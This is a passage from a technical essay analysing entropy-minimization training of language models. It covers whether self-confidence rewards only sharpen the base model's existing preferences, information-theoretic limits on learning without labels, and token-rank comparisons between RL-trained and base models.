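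Another condition is that each ideal update measures the penalty from the current model, so the starting point moves every time. If the penalty were always measured from the original base model, as in the formula for the power distribution above, the model in the example would reach 0.64 and stay there.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, drawing 1,024 answers at each step. The majority result, meaning the most common one, never changed for any problem. Its probability started between 7% and 15% and was above 98% after 50 steps.

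Ordinary training runs in the same paper use eight answers per problem, so the majority is less likely to be stable. If a model gives one result 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the less common result will win a vote of eight about 17% of the time. A few such votes early in training could reverse the model's preference.

### How far the result extends to entropy

The paper's abstract claims more broadly that "all intrinsic methods converge toward sharpening the model's initial distribution". But for rewards other than majority voting, He and colleagues give only what they call a proof sketch, in the appendix. The sketch assumes that the more probable of two answers always gets the higher reward, and that training updates respond to this difference as expected. It doesn't cover self-certainty, the reward Zhao and colleagues used, because self-certainty doesn't always give the more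 probable answer the higher reward.

The property holds when the reward is the probability of the whole answer. It doesn't always hold for token entropy, although the paper groups token entropy with the rewards that the sketch covers. In the two-token example, the entropy at the first position is 0.67 nats for every answer. At the second position it is 2.30 nats after A and 0.33 nats after B. Both answers that start with B therefore get the same reward, which is higher than the reward for any answer that starts with A. But one of them has a probability of 0.04, which is lower than the 0.06 for each answer that starts with A.

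He and colleagues also derive the ideal single update for this reward:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t\Big)$$

With β = 1, this raises the probability of the answer through B from 0.040 to 0.064 and lowers that of each answer through A from 0.060 to 0.036. The update therefore moves probability from more probable answers to a less probable one. That is sharpening by definition if the self-reward is negative entropy, but not if the self-reward is the probability of the whole answer, at least for this pair of answers.

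Averaging over length creates a similar problem for rewards based on log-probability. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.65 per token has a total probability of 0.42. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of 0.35, but it gets the larger reward because its average log-probability is higher. The sequence version of EM-RL that Agarwal and colleagues used avoids this because it doesn't divide by length.

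That method still differs from the maximum-likelihood case in one respect, because its reward comes from the model in training and changes along with it. Including the penalty, the quantity that training tries to maximize is

$$-H(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = -(1-\beta)\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log p(y \mid x)]$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy over complete answers. Agarwal and colleagues set β to 0.001. For any β between zero and one, the best possible solution puts all the probability on the base model's most probable answer. But putting all the probability on any other answer is a local optimum, because the first small move away from it costs more in entropy than it gains from the second term. Where training ends up can therefore depend on which answers the model happened to sample early on.

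Theorem 1 makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that entropy minimization amplifies the base model's preferences. It also doesn't show which answer will end up most probable.

### When sharpening helps and when it hurts

In the two-token example, sharpening can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which answer is correct. If the correct result is 15, the base model is right 36% of the time, and the power distribution with power 2 raises that to 78%. If the correct result is 12, the same operation lowers accuracy from 60% to 22%. Majority-vote training would have the opposite effect, raising accuracy to 100% if the answer is 12 and lowering it to zero if it is 15.

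Sharpening can turn a model that is usually wrong into one that is usually right. This only requires the correct answer to be more probable than any single wrong answer, even if the wrong answers are more probable in total. In the sequence from 0.40 to 0.93, the model could have started with the correct answer as its most common one, alongside dozens of rarer wrong answers.

He and colleagues looked for such reversals by training the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it stayed right or stayed wrong as the model became more confident. On the two problems that improved, the highest-reward sample was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong.

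The overall effect on a test therefore depends on confidence-correctness alignment, the degree to which a model is more certain of correct answers than incorrect ones. To test this, Huang and colleagues drew up to 50 answers per question from several models and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This beat taking a single random sample in every combination of model and task, and correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Results against greedy decoding, a harder baseline, were mixed, though every model improved on at least one task.

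Some of these gains remained after the team fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on its own most probable answers. Compared with greedy decoding before training, its accuracy rose by 19% in relative terms on MATH and by about 2% on the easier GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

In a few cases, choosing among more samples lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. Some models were too weak at the task for their probabilities to be informative. In other cases, the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the working, as with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Dividing the log-probability by length or taking a majority vote generally produced larger gains. Whether sharpening helps can therefore depend on the self-reward, even for the same model and questions.

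Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, 2026) studied whether models become more correct as they become more certain while working through a problem. They proved that a fall in entropy doesn't by itself imply that the right answer has become more probable. They then stopped models at several points in their reasoning to estimate the entropy over final answers and the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the correlation between falling entropy and rising probability of the correct answer for six of their sixteen models.

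| Model | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 0.68 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |

On GSM8K, the base Qwen models, meaning those with no instruction tuning, already have a strong positive correlation, while the Llama and Gemma models acquire one only through instruction tuning. This may partly explain why entropy minimization works so well on Qwen. Correlations are lower on the harder MATH problems, and Qwen2.5-3B's falls to about zero.

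These correlations predict the effects of training imperfectly, because they describe how certainty changes within a single answer, whereas sharpening depends on comparisons between answers. Agarwal and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same mathematics problems as Qwen. Llama had a positive correlation of 0.49 on MATH, but its average over five mathematics tests rose only from 19.6 to at most 20.5, compared with 25.6 for RLOO with correct answers. On Minerva, every version of entropy minimization lowered the score, from 22.4 to about 19. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's confidence is unreliable because it lacks some of the reasoning habits that Qwen has.

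They also tried a task where they expected confidence to be a poor guide. The model reads statements about a person's values and predicts whether that person would agree with a new one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training, 66.0% after EM-FT and the token version of EM-RL, and 66.3% after the sequence version. They argue that the model's confidence reflects broad assumptions from pretraining, which are of little use for predicting what one individual thinks. The flat scores are consistent with this, but the model could also have been nearly certain of most of its predictions already, so that lowering its entropy further would have changed very few of them.

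## What counts as new knowledge or a new capability

Entropy minimization can raise a score by 20 points or more with a suitable model and test. Yet one can argue on general grounds, without experiments, that the method cannot teach a model anything new. This argument works well for facts about the world but has little bearing on mathematics, where the largest gains occur.

### The data-processing argument

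The argument has three premises:

1. The loss depends only on the model's own outputs. The trained model is therefore the result of a calculation on the base model, the prompts and some random numbers.
2. No calculation can create information about the world that its inputs lack.
3. Neither the prompts nor the random numbers add any such information to what the base model already has.

If all three are true, the trained model contains no information about the world that the base model lacked. Huang and colleagues open their paper with this objection to self-improvement. This objection is also the best support for Gao and colleagues' view that entropy minimization adds no knowledge.

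The premise about calculations is a theorem, known as the data-processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, written *I*(*W*; *X*), which is the average number of bits by which learning *X* reduces our uncertainty about *W*. For any function *t*,

$$I(W; t(X)) \le I(W; X)$$

Suppose a file contains three digits of a random seven-digit phone number. A program that reads only this file can't guess the other four digits better than chance, no matter how long it runs.

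To apply this to training, let *W* be the facts of interest, $\theta_0$ the base model's weights, *D* the prompts, *R* the random numbers and $\theta_1$ the trained weights. If the random numbers are independent of everything else, then

$$I(W;\theta_1) \le I(W;\theta_0, D, R) = I(W;\theta_0) + I(W; D \mid \theta_0)$$

The last term is the information the prompts add to what the base model already has. Unless it is zero, the model could learn something from them.

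### Facts in the prompts

The prompts people write can contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. If a question includes the name of the winner of an election held after pretraining, the model may repeat the name in its answers, and training then makes those answers more probable. The effect is weaker than in pretraining because the loss that Gao and colleagues use covers only the answer tokens, so the model isn't directly trained to predict the prompt.

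The sail problem, the only prompt in their main experiment, is 62 words long. Its only general claim about nature is that the pressure rises with the cube of the wind speed, which is wrong because it rises with the square. The model cannot have learned much physics from it. The 35,000 mathematics problems that Agarwal and colleagues used contain far more text, but the training did not include their solutions.

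### Labels that enter through selection

A random seed picked blindly contains no information about the right answers. But if a researcher tries 16 seeds and keeps the one with the best test score, the choice depends on the answer key, so some information about the answers reaches the final model.

Gao and colleagues use labels in two ways. They describe their pool of problems as unlabeled, but to choose the training problem, they sample several answers to each one, mark every answer right or wrong, which requires an answer key, and pick the problem whose marks vary most. They also use labels when they report peak results from a project in which they trained 13,440 models. Agarwal and colleagues use labels more sparingly, to decide when to stop training.

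We can bound how much information such choices carry. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) measure what they call information usage, the mutual information between an analyst's choice of result and the noise in the results. A choice among *m* options can carry at most log₂ *m* bits on average. The table applies this limit to Gao and colleagues' work, using generous assumptions for the pool size and the number of possible stopping points.

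| Choice | Options | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Training problem | 1,000,000 (assumed) | 19.9 |
| Best of all trained models | 13,440 | 13.7 |
| Step at which to stop | 100 (assumed) | 6.6 |
| Total | | 40.3 |

After training, the model answered about 129 more of the 500 MATH-500 problems correctly. If each answer is one of about a thousand possibilities, writing down 129 of them takes about 1,300 bits. The choices carry at most forty bits, so the model cannot have gotten those answers from them. For Agarwal and colleagues the limit is even lower, since choosing among 200 possible stopping points carries less than eight bits.

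Selection can also inflate a score by favouring lucky results. Russo and Zou prove that the average inflation is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

where σ measures the noise in each score and *I* is the information usage, here in nats. For a test of 500 independent problems, σ is at most 2.24 percentage points. Picking the best of 16 runs can then add at most 5.3 points of luck on average, and picking the best of all 13,440 models just under ten. The reported gain on MATH-500 was 25.8 points, so luck on the test cannot account for all of it. (The bound does not cover real differences between runs. The best run may be a better model than a typical one, as well as a luckier one.)

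### When a few bits are enough

Forty bits is far too little to teach a model the answers to a test, but it might be enough to change which of its existing abilities it uses. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching one by how much information the model absorbs in training. Their measure is

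$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on the *i*-th training label just before it trains on that label, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. A loss measured in bits is the length of the message needed to give the model the right label. Suppose the loss is five bits on each of the first ten labels and one bit on each of the next 90, and the finished model's average loss on new examples is one bit. The model has then absorbed 50 + 90 − 100 = 40 bits. If the labels are random, the expected result is zero, because learning them doesn't help with new examples.

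One example can give a model a lot of information. As Donoway and colleagues point out, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?". A model that can add may only need to see which kind of response the questioner wants. Even a yes-or-no label can carry more than one bit when it is surprising. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one predicts "yes" for some input, a "yes" eliminates the other 1,023 and so carries ten bits.

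Experiments support the idea that eliciting an existing capability takes little information. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can often elicit a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a new capability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from training all of them.

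In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school word problems by reinforcement learning with correct answers, but let training adjust only 13 numbers. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Everything the model learned had to fit into 26 bytes, which is too little space for much new knowledge of arithmetic. Part of the 15-point gain may come from how the researchers ran the test, because another comparison in the same paper puts the model at 88.2% before training.

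Selection effects of 40 bits are therefore not negligible. They could help pick out a training run that moves the model into a better way of working, or just into the answer format the grading program expects, and either change would be elicitation.

The gains from entropy minimization show that sampled answers can contain a useful signal for improving performance even without a reward attached, at least for models whose confidence tends to track correctness. Morris and colleagues also argue that such answers contain no useful signal, which is too strong.

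### Information that takes work to use

The data-processing inequality does not account for the computation needed to use information. A 600-digit number, for example, completely determines its prime factors, so a model asked to factor it is missing no information in Shannon's sense. If the model cannot answer, it lacks only the computation. The same is true of every well-posed problem on a mathematics test, once the model has the definitions and axioms. The inequality therefore cannot rule out even a perfect score on such a test after entropy minimization.

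Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that takes computation into account. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer can afford to run. The remaining uncertainty about *Y* given *X* is the smallest average loss that any predictor in the set achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

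The usable information is the amount by which access to *X* reduces this loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where ∅ means that the predictor gets no input.

A long encrypted message might contain an order to attack or an order to retreat, with equal odds. If the encryption key is public, as in RSA, an observer with unlimited computing power could recover the text, so the message has one bit of mutual information with the order. An observer who can only run ordinary language software on the message gets almost no usable information from it. After decryption, the same software gets the full bit, so a calculation has raised the usable information from about zero bits to one.

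Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The inequality still holds for mutual information but fails for usable information, which is a different quantity. The two quantities are the same if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor.

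Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a limited observer can learn from what looks random to it. They consider all programs that can predict the data *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the program *P* that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log 1/P(X)]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data using that program. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, or the structure that the observer can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable.

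Both quantities can grow through computation alone. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from a random one. Finzi and colleagues prove that this stretching raises the time-bounded entropy by nearly the full difference in length, although the string's Shannon entropy cannot exceed the seed's. The added information is noise, but other computations produce structure.

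To show the difference, they trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of zeros and ones that change step by step under a fixed rule. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps. With rule 15, the models quickly learned a simple pattern, and there was little more to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the results from random ones. With rule 54, they kept improving as they trained for longer, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are almost equally short, and the computation spent on each was the same.

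These results help explain what Huang and colleagues mean by calling self-improvement "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one". Training can do some of the search for high-scoring answers in advance and store the result in the weights. The trained model then has more usable information than the base model, even though its mutual information with the world has not increased.

How much a model could work out in this way during entropy minimization also depends on how much computation the training uses. In the main experiment of Gao and colleagues, the model generates 640 answers to the sail problem, 64 for each of ten updates. It seems unlikely that this is enough to derive new methods for number theory or programming. A longer run on thousands of problems leaves more room for discovery, but it still favours whatever the model is confident about.

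### Reach and elicitation

Knowledge counts as new only if no amount of computation could have recovered it from the base model, whereas whether a capability is new depends on a stated computation budget. Training can therefore add a new capability without adding new knowledge.

- A model's **reach** is the set of problems that it solves at least once within a stated number of attempts.
- **Elicitation** makes a model reliably do something that it could already do within the stated budget.

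A problem can be within a model's reach even if the model lacks the capability to solve it, because a capability requires reliable success. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, the problem is within its reach given several thousand attempts, but nobody would rely on the model to solve it.

The budget is necessary because softmax gives every answer some probability. Some sampling rules do cut off improbable tokens, but that is a choice about how to run the model. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that training can make an answer that was too rare to observe common enough to observe.

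If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1% in ten attempts, 63% in a thousand and 99.3% in five thousand. After 1,000 failures, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.3%, so the model may still be able to solve the problem.

Whether training counts as adding a new capability or as elicitation can depend on the budget. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues on difficult graph-colouring puzzles, reinforcement learning with correct answers raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but given 2,048 attempts, the model solved every puzzle both before and after training. The budget also includes the length of each answer, the temperature and the prompt, since each can change *s*.

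### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to four things that a model might learn to produce on demand.

| Case | New knowledge? | New capability? |
|---|---|---|
| A password that the base model outputs once in 10¹² tries | Depends on how the model ranks it | Yes, for any ordinary budget |
| A theorem that follows from axioms the model knows | No | Yes, if the base model could not prove it within the budget |
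| Mastery of a game whose rules the model knows | No | Yes, if the base model could not play well within the budget |
| A fact absent from the training data | Yes | Yes, if the budget is too small for guessing |

If a model gives the correct password a probability of one in 10¹², we have to compare that with chance to tell how much information the model has about the password. There are about 2 × 10¹¹ passwords of eight lowercase letters, so if the password is a random one of that kind, a blind guess would do better than the model. If it is a random string of 20 letters and digits, with capitals allowed, there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities. The model's odds are then far better than chance, and it has about 79 of the 119 bits that specify the password.

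Whether the other 40 bits count as new knowledge depends on whether the password is the most probable string the model could output. If it is, a long enough search through the model's own probabilities would find it, so learning to produce it adds no new knowledge. If other strings are more probable, someone has to try the candidates on a login screen, which supplies the missing information from outside the model.

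*Inside-Out* (2025) describes similar cases with ordinary facts, in which a model ranks a correct answer above every incorrect candidate but never generates it in 1,000 attempts. The ranking must use something other than the output probabilities, because if the correct answer were the most probable, the model would generate it more often than the incorrect ones. Entropy minimization uses only the output probabilities, so it has no direct way to make the model produce such an answer, and may make it even less likely.

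*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) looks for facts that a model has stored but fails to recall. It gives the model the first token of the correct answer and has the model generate the rest. As a control, it also tries incorrect first tokens of the same type and prior probability. If the model can complete the answer when given only the correct first token, the fact was already in its weights.

A theorem that follows from the axioms is not new knowledge by the definition above, because a program that listed all possible proofs in order of length and checked each one would eventually prove it. This is stricter than everyday usage, and Finzi and colleagues themselves write of mathematicians deriving new knowledge from axioms. But the strict definition matches what the data-processing inequality rules out, while the everyday sense mixes facts that a model could work out with facts that it could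 only learn from outside. A model that starts to prove theorems it could not prove before, within a fixed budget, has gained a new capability, which no theorem of information theory rules out.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Finzi and colleagues use it as their main example of learning without outside data. The rules of chess determine the value of every position, so unlimited computation could work out perfect play from the rules alone.

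AlphaZero shows that a system can gain a great deal without new data, but it is a poor model for entropy minimization. The rules determine who has won each game, and that result corrects the program when it is confident and wrong. A language model that trains on its own confidence gets no such correction.

**The missing fact.** Suppose a stranger's seven-digit phone number is random and appears nowhere in the training data. The model may still output it about once in ten million tries, as often as any other number. In ten million tries, the model has a 63% chance of producing it at least once, so with a large enough budget, someone who can check the answers could get the number by luck alone. Nothing in the model distinguishes it from the other numbers, and the data-processing argument applies in full. Entropy minimization could make the model nearly certain of one number, but the chance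 that it is the right one would still be one in ten million.

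## What the shift in logits shows

No theorem rules out entropy minimization giving a model a new capability in mathematics, so we have to look at trained models. Gao and colleagues examined the logits of their models and concluded that entropy minimization shapes a model's distribution rather than teaching it anything. Their measurements can't support that conclusion, but there is a better way to test it.

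### The experiment

The team took 20 problems from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and had four models answer each one. The models were the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model after entropy minimization (EM), the same model after reinforcement learning (RL) with correct answers, and a version that had EM first and then RL. For each model, they pooled the logits from its 20 answers into one long list and computed the skewness of the list:

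$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\sum_i (z_i-\mu)^3}{n\,\sigma^3}$$

Here μ is the mean of the *n* logits and σ is their standard deviation. Skewness is positive if the list has a long tail of unusually high logits and negative if it has a long tail of unusually low ones. (The paper's notation pools all 80 answers from the four models, but the results are separate for each model.)

Logit skewness rose after EM and fell after RL. In the model trained with EM and then RL, it was 1.54 after EM and 1.47 after RL.

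Gao and colleagues infer that EM stretches the upper tail of the logit distribution by raising the logits of tokens that were already likely. They think RL instead demotes tokens that the base model rated highly but that fit poorly with the correct answers, and promotes tokens that ranked low. They also argue that EM's shift is better than RL's because it gives the model more candidate tokens to choose from. This seems to conflict with the method, since more plausible candidates at each position would mean higher entropy, and EM lowers entropy. The abstract of a later version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, instead describes the shift as amplifying likely tokens and suppressing unlikely ones.

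### Sampling temperature and the order of training

Two further experiments seem to support this picture. In the first, Gao and colleagues evaluated the trained models at different sampling temperatures. As the temperature rose, the EM models' average score on four mathematics tests fell steadily, while the RL models' scores often improved. The proposed explanation is that EM leaves good tokens at the top of the ranking, where greedy decoding selects them, while RL lifts good tokens out of the tail but only to the middle, so sampling them requires a higher temperature.

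We would expect sharpening to produce a falling curve, but this is a weak test. Suppose EM only doubled every logit. Sampling from the trained model at a temperature of 1 would then be the same as sampling from the base model at 0.5. The trained model's curve would be the base model's curve stretched to twice its width, so it would fall at the corresponding temperatures wherever the base model's curve falls. It is therefore more useful to compare the EM model with its own base model at a range of temperatures.

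The pattern for RL models may not be general either. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested an RL-trained version of Qwen3-4B on 120 competition problems. The model's pass@256 was 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. The highest temperature wasn't the best, even though it makes answers more varied, which should help most when a model has 256 attempts. But the differences amount to fewer than four problems, so they show no clear trend.

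The second experiment changed the order of training. RL after EM consistently raised scores, whereas EM after RL steadily lowered them. For example, EM on a single problem lowered the average score of SimpleRL-Zoo, a model that another group had trained with RL, from 49.3 to 44.5. Its score fell on all six tests, most of all on AMC23, from 55.3 to 45.9. These drops appeared even though Gao and colleagues report peak scores for EM.

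They suggest that EM makes the distortions from RL worse and locks the model into narrow, overconfident outputs. This may be right, but a simpler explanation is that only RL checks answers. RL can therefore correct a model from many starting points, while EM helps only if the model still has harmful uncertainty to remove. If RL has already removed most of it, EM may overshoot from the first step, as it eventually does on a base model. We would expect the same asymmetry whether or not EM had taught the model anything. Testing whether EM is useful preparation for RL would require comparing EM followed by RL with the same amount of RL applied directly to the base model.

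### What skewness leaves out

The formula for skewness subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to every logit at a position, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the skewness there unchanged. Changing the temperature multiplies every logit by a positive constant. If EM worked only by lowering the temperature, the skewness at each position would therefore stay the same, however certain the model became.

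The table shows this for the four-token example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. Each row makes one change to the original logits.

| Change | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" | Skewness | Entropy in bits | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.21 | 1.75 | "all" |
| Temperature of 0.1 | 12 | 9 | 1 | −5 | −0.21 | 0.28 | "all" |
| Swap the top two | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.21 | 1.75 | "the" |
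| Raise the highest | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | "all" |
| Reduce the lowest | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −4.0 | −1.03 | 1.48 | "all" |

Swapping the logits of "all" and "the" changes what the model writes under greedy decoding but doesn't change the skewness, which depends only on the logit values, not on which token has which value. So skewness can't show whether RL reranked tokens, which is the main thing Gao and colleagues use it for. It also doesn't measure confidence, because entropy falls in both of the last two rows, while skewness rises in one and falls in the other.

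So the fall in skewness after RL doesn't mean RL made the model less certain. RL often makes models more certain. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of the first token in an answer falls steadily during RL. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that entropy can fall even when the rewards are random. Entropy fell this way in small models from three families, under a common setting that puts symmetric limits on how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability.

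Other versions of RL have a different effect. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, loosens the upper limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability, so unlikely tokens can gain more. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B with DAPO and found that positions where the base model was uncertain tended to gain the most entropy. The most uncertain fifth of positions before training overlapped by more than 86% with the most uncertain fifth after it.

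Wang and colleagues derive the condition that separates these cases, using the push that entropy minimization would give to each token's logit. When a GRPO update rewards a token, entropy falls if that token's push is above the average push, weighted by the model's probabilities, and rises if it is below. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pushes were 0.168, −0.052 and −0.116, which average to 0.045. Rewarding the first token therefore lowers entropy, and rewarding either of the others raises it. Gao and colleagues are right that promoting less likely tokens spreads the distribution out, at least until the promoted token becomes likely itself. But detecting this requires measuring entropy and ranks rather than skewness.

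### Problems with pooling

Pooling logits across positions makes the result even harder to interpret. Suppose a model assigns logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0 at each of two positions. The skewness of the eight pooled values is 1.15. Adding 3 to every logit at the second position doesn't change any probability, but the pooled skewness drops to 0.14. A model's logits can shift like this from one position to the next, and training may change those shifts.

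The pool also consists almost entirely of tokens that the model will never choose. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a token whose logit is ten standard deviations above the mean contributes 10³/150,000, or about 0.007, to the skewness. Ten such tokens at every position would contribute about 0.07, as much as the whole difference between 1.54 and 1.47. Most of a skewness near 1.5 must therefore come from the thousands of tokens with lower logits. EM has almost no direct effect on these, because its gradient on a logit shrinks as the token's probability falls. Any change in their logits is mainly a side effect of changes to shared weights.

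Finally, each model wrote its own answers, so the four pools come from different texts. If one model writes more formulas and another more prose, their skewness could differ even if both would assign identical logits to the same text. With only 20 answers per model, a few long ones could also strongly affect the total.

The rise in skewness is evidence that entropy minimization changed the logits, possibly in a way that a single change of temperature couldn't. It doesn't show whether the model's choices changed.

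### Comparing ranks on the same text

A more direct method is to give both models the same text and compare their rankings at each position. In one version, described in *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), the trained model writes an answer, the base model processes it, and the researchers record each token's rank under the base model. A rank of 1 means the base model would also have put that token first. The researchers then count how many tokens rank below third. Changing the temperature or adding a constant to every logit doesn't affect the ranks, so this method detects only changes in the order of tokens.

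It matters whether the researchers record the token the trained model sampled or its most probable token, because sampling produces lower-ranked tokens even without training. In the four-token example, the base model samples a token other than its most probable one 56% of the time.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used such ranks to compare RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same mathematics problems, using a larger model's solutions as the examples to imitate. The average rank shift was 0.98 for RL and 10.6 for one of the fine-tuned models. On a short word puzzle, 15 tokens changed rank in the RL model's answer, compared with 390 in a fine-tuned model's. Many of the tokens RL moved were connecting words such as "But" and "So". The averages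 are hard to interpret, though, because one token from far down the ranking can outweigh hundreds that stayed in place.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, avoid this problem by counting changes in the top token. They had the base model answer the MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding and recorded the token that an RL-trained model ranked first at each position. The first two columns of figures in the table show the percentage of positions where this token differed from the base model's top token. PPO is another standard RL algorithm.

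| Base model and training | New top token from base top five | New top token from outside it | Mean base rank of new top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03 | 0.01 | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96 | 0.12 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29 | 0.02 | 2.25 |

The RL and base models have the same top token at about 96% of positions or more. Where they differ, the RL model's top token is usually the base model's second choice. These differences occur mostly where the base model was uncertain, with about 8 to 13 times the entropy of other positions. According to the paper's text, no promoted token came from outside the base model's top five, but its table shows a few. In the PPO model, these make up about 3% of all changes, or roughly one token in an 800-token answer.

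*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on text written by the RL models. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions, one from DAPO and one from a more conservative GRPO recipe, on AIME competition problems. The next-token distributions were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and 98% for GRPO. Even where they differed substantially, the RL model's first choice was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and 90% for GRPO. The base model gave DAPO's first choice a probability below 0.01 at about 5% of these positions, and GRPO's at almost none.

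The tokens that RL promotes to first place were mostly ranked second or third already, and greedy decoding selects them once they are first. These results don't fit the idea that RL mainly moves tokens from the tail to the middle of the ranking.

### Do a few changed tokens explain the gain?

Akgül and colleagues tested whether the few choices that RL changes are the ones that raise the score. They let the base model write greedily and replaced its token wherever the RL model had a different first choice. This reproduced the RL model's accuracy exactly in all four cases, as it had to, because the resulting text is what the RL model would have written greedily by itself. Their control, which replaced tokens with random alternatives from the base model's top 20, is more informative. It did no better than leaving the base model alone, and often did worse.

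Meng and colleagues ran a stronger test by limiting the number of replacements. The base model wrote the answer, but the RL model supplied the next token wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set threshold, until the limit was reached. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer (4% of the total) with the GRPO model's tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, the level of the GRPO model itself. Inserting 29 of the base model's tokens into the GRPO model's answers brought accuracy back down to 8%. The DAPO model's larger gain, from 8% to 44%, took about 280 replacements. In each case accuracy changed gradually with the number of replacements, so no single token was decisive.

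This is good evidence that the gain from RL depends on a small share of token choices. It is weaker evidence for the claim by Akgül and colleagues that RL selects among existing solutions and doesn't add capabilities, because each changed token may be plausible on its own while the complete answer is extremely improbable. If an answer depends on 40 changed tokens, each with a probability of 0.2 under the base model, the probability that the base model makes all 40 choices is 0.2⁴⁰, or about one in 10²⁸. The base model might still solve the problem by another route, but we can't tell from the ranks. We would have to sample from the base model and count how often it succeeds.

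### The missing audit

None of these studies measures token ranks in a model trained by entropy minimization (EM). The closest observation is in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), which notes that EM may eventually cause overconfidence and make models omit transition tokens, the kind of connecting words that RL promotes.

The same method would work for EM and would be more informative than skewness. If EM acted on each position separately, the base and EM-trained models would have the same top token at every position of a shared text. The rate at which their top tokens differed would therefore measure how much the shared weights had altered the model's choices. If the rate were close to zero, the gain would have to come mostly from fewer unlucky samples, and greedy decoding from the base model should score almost as well. If it were a few per cent,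 as in the RL models, one would need a replacement test to see whether those changes caused the gain. Even then, the result would be compatible with some kinds of sharpening, because a power distribution over whole answers can also change the top token.

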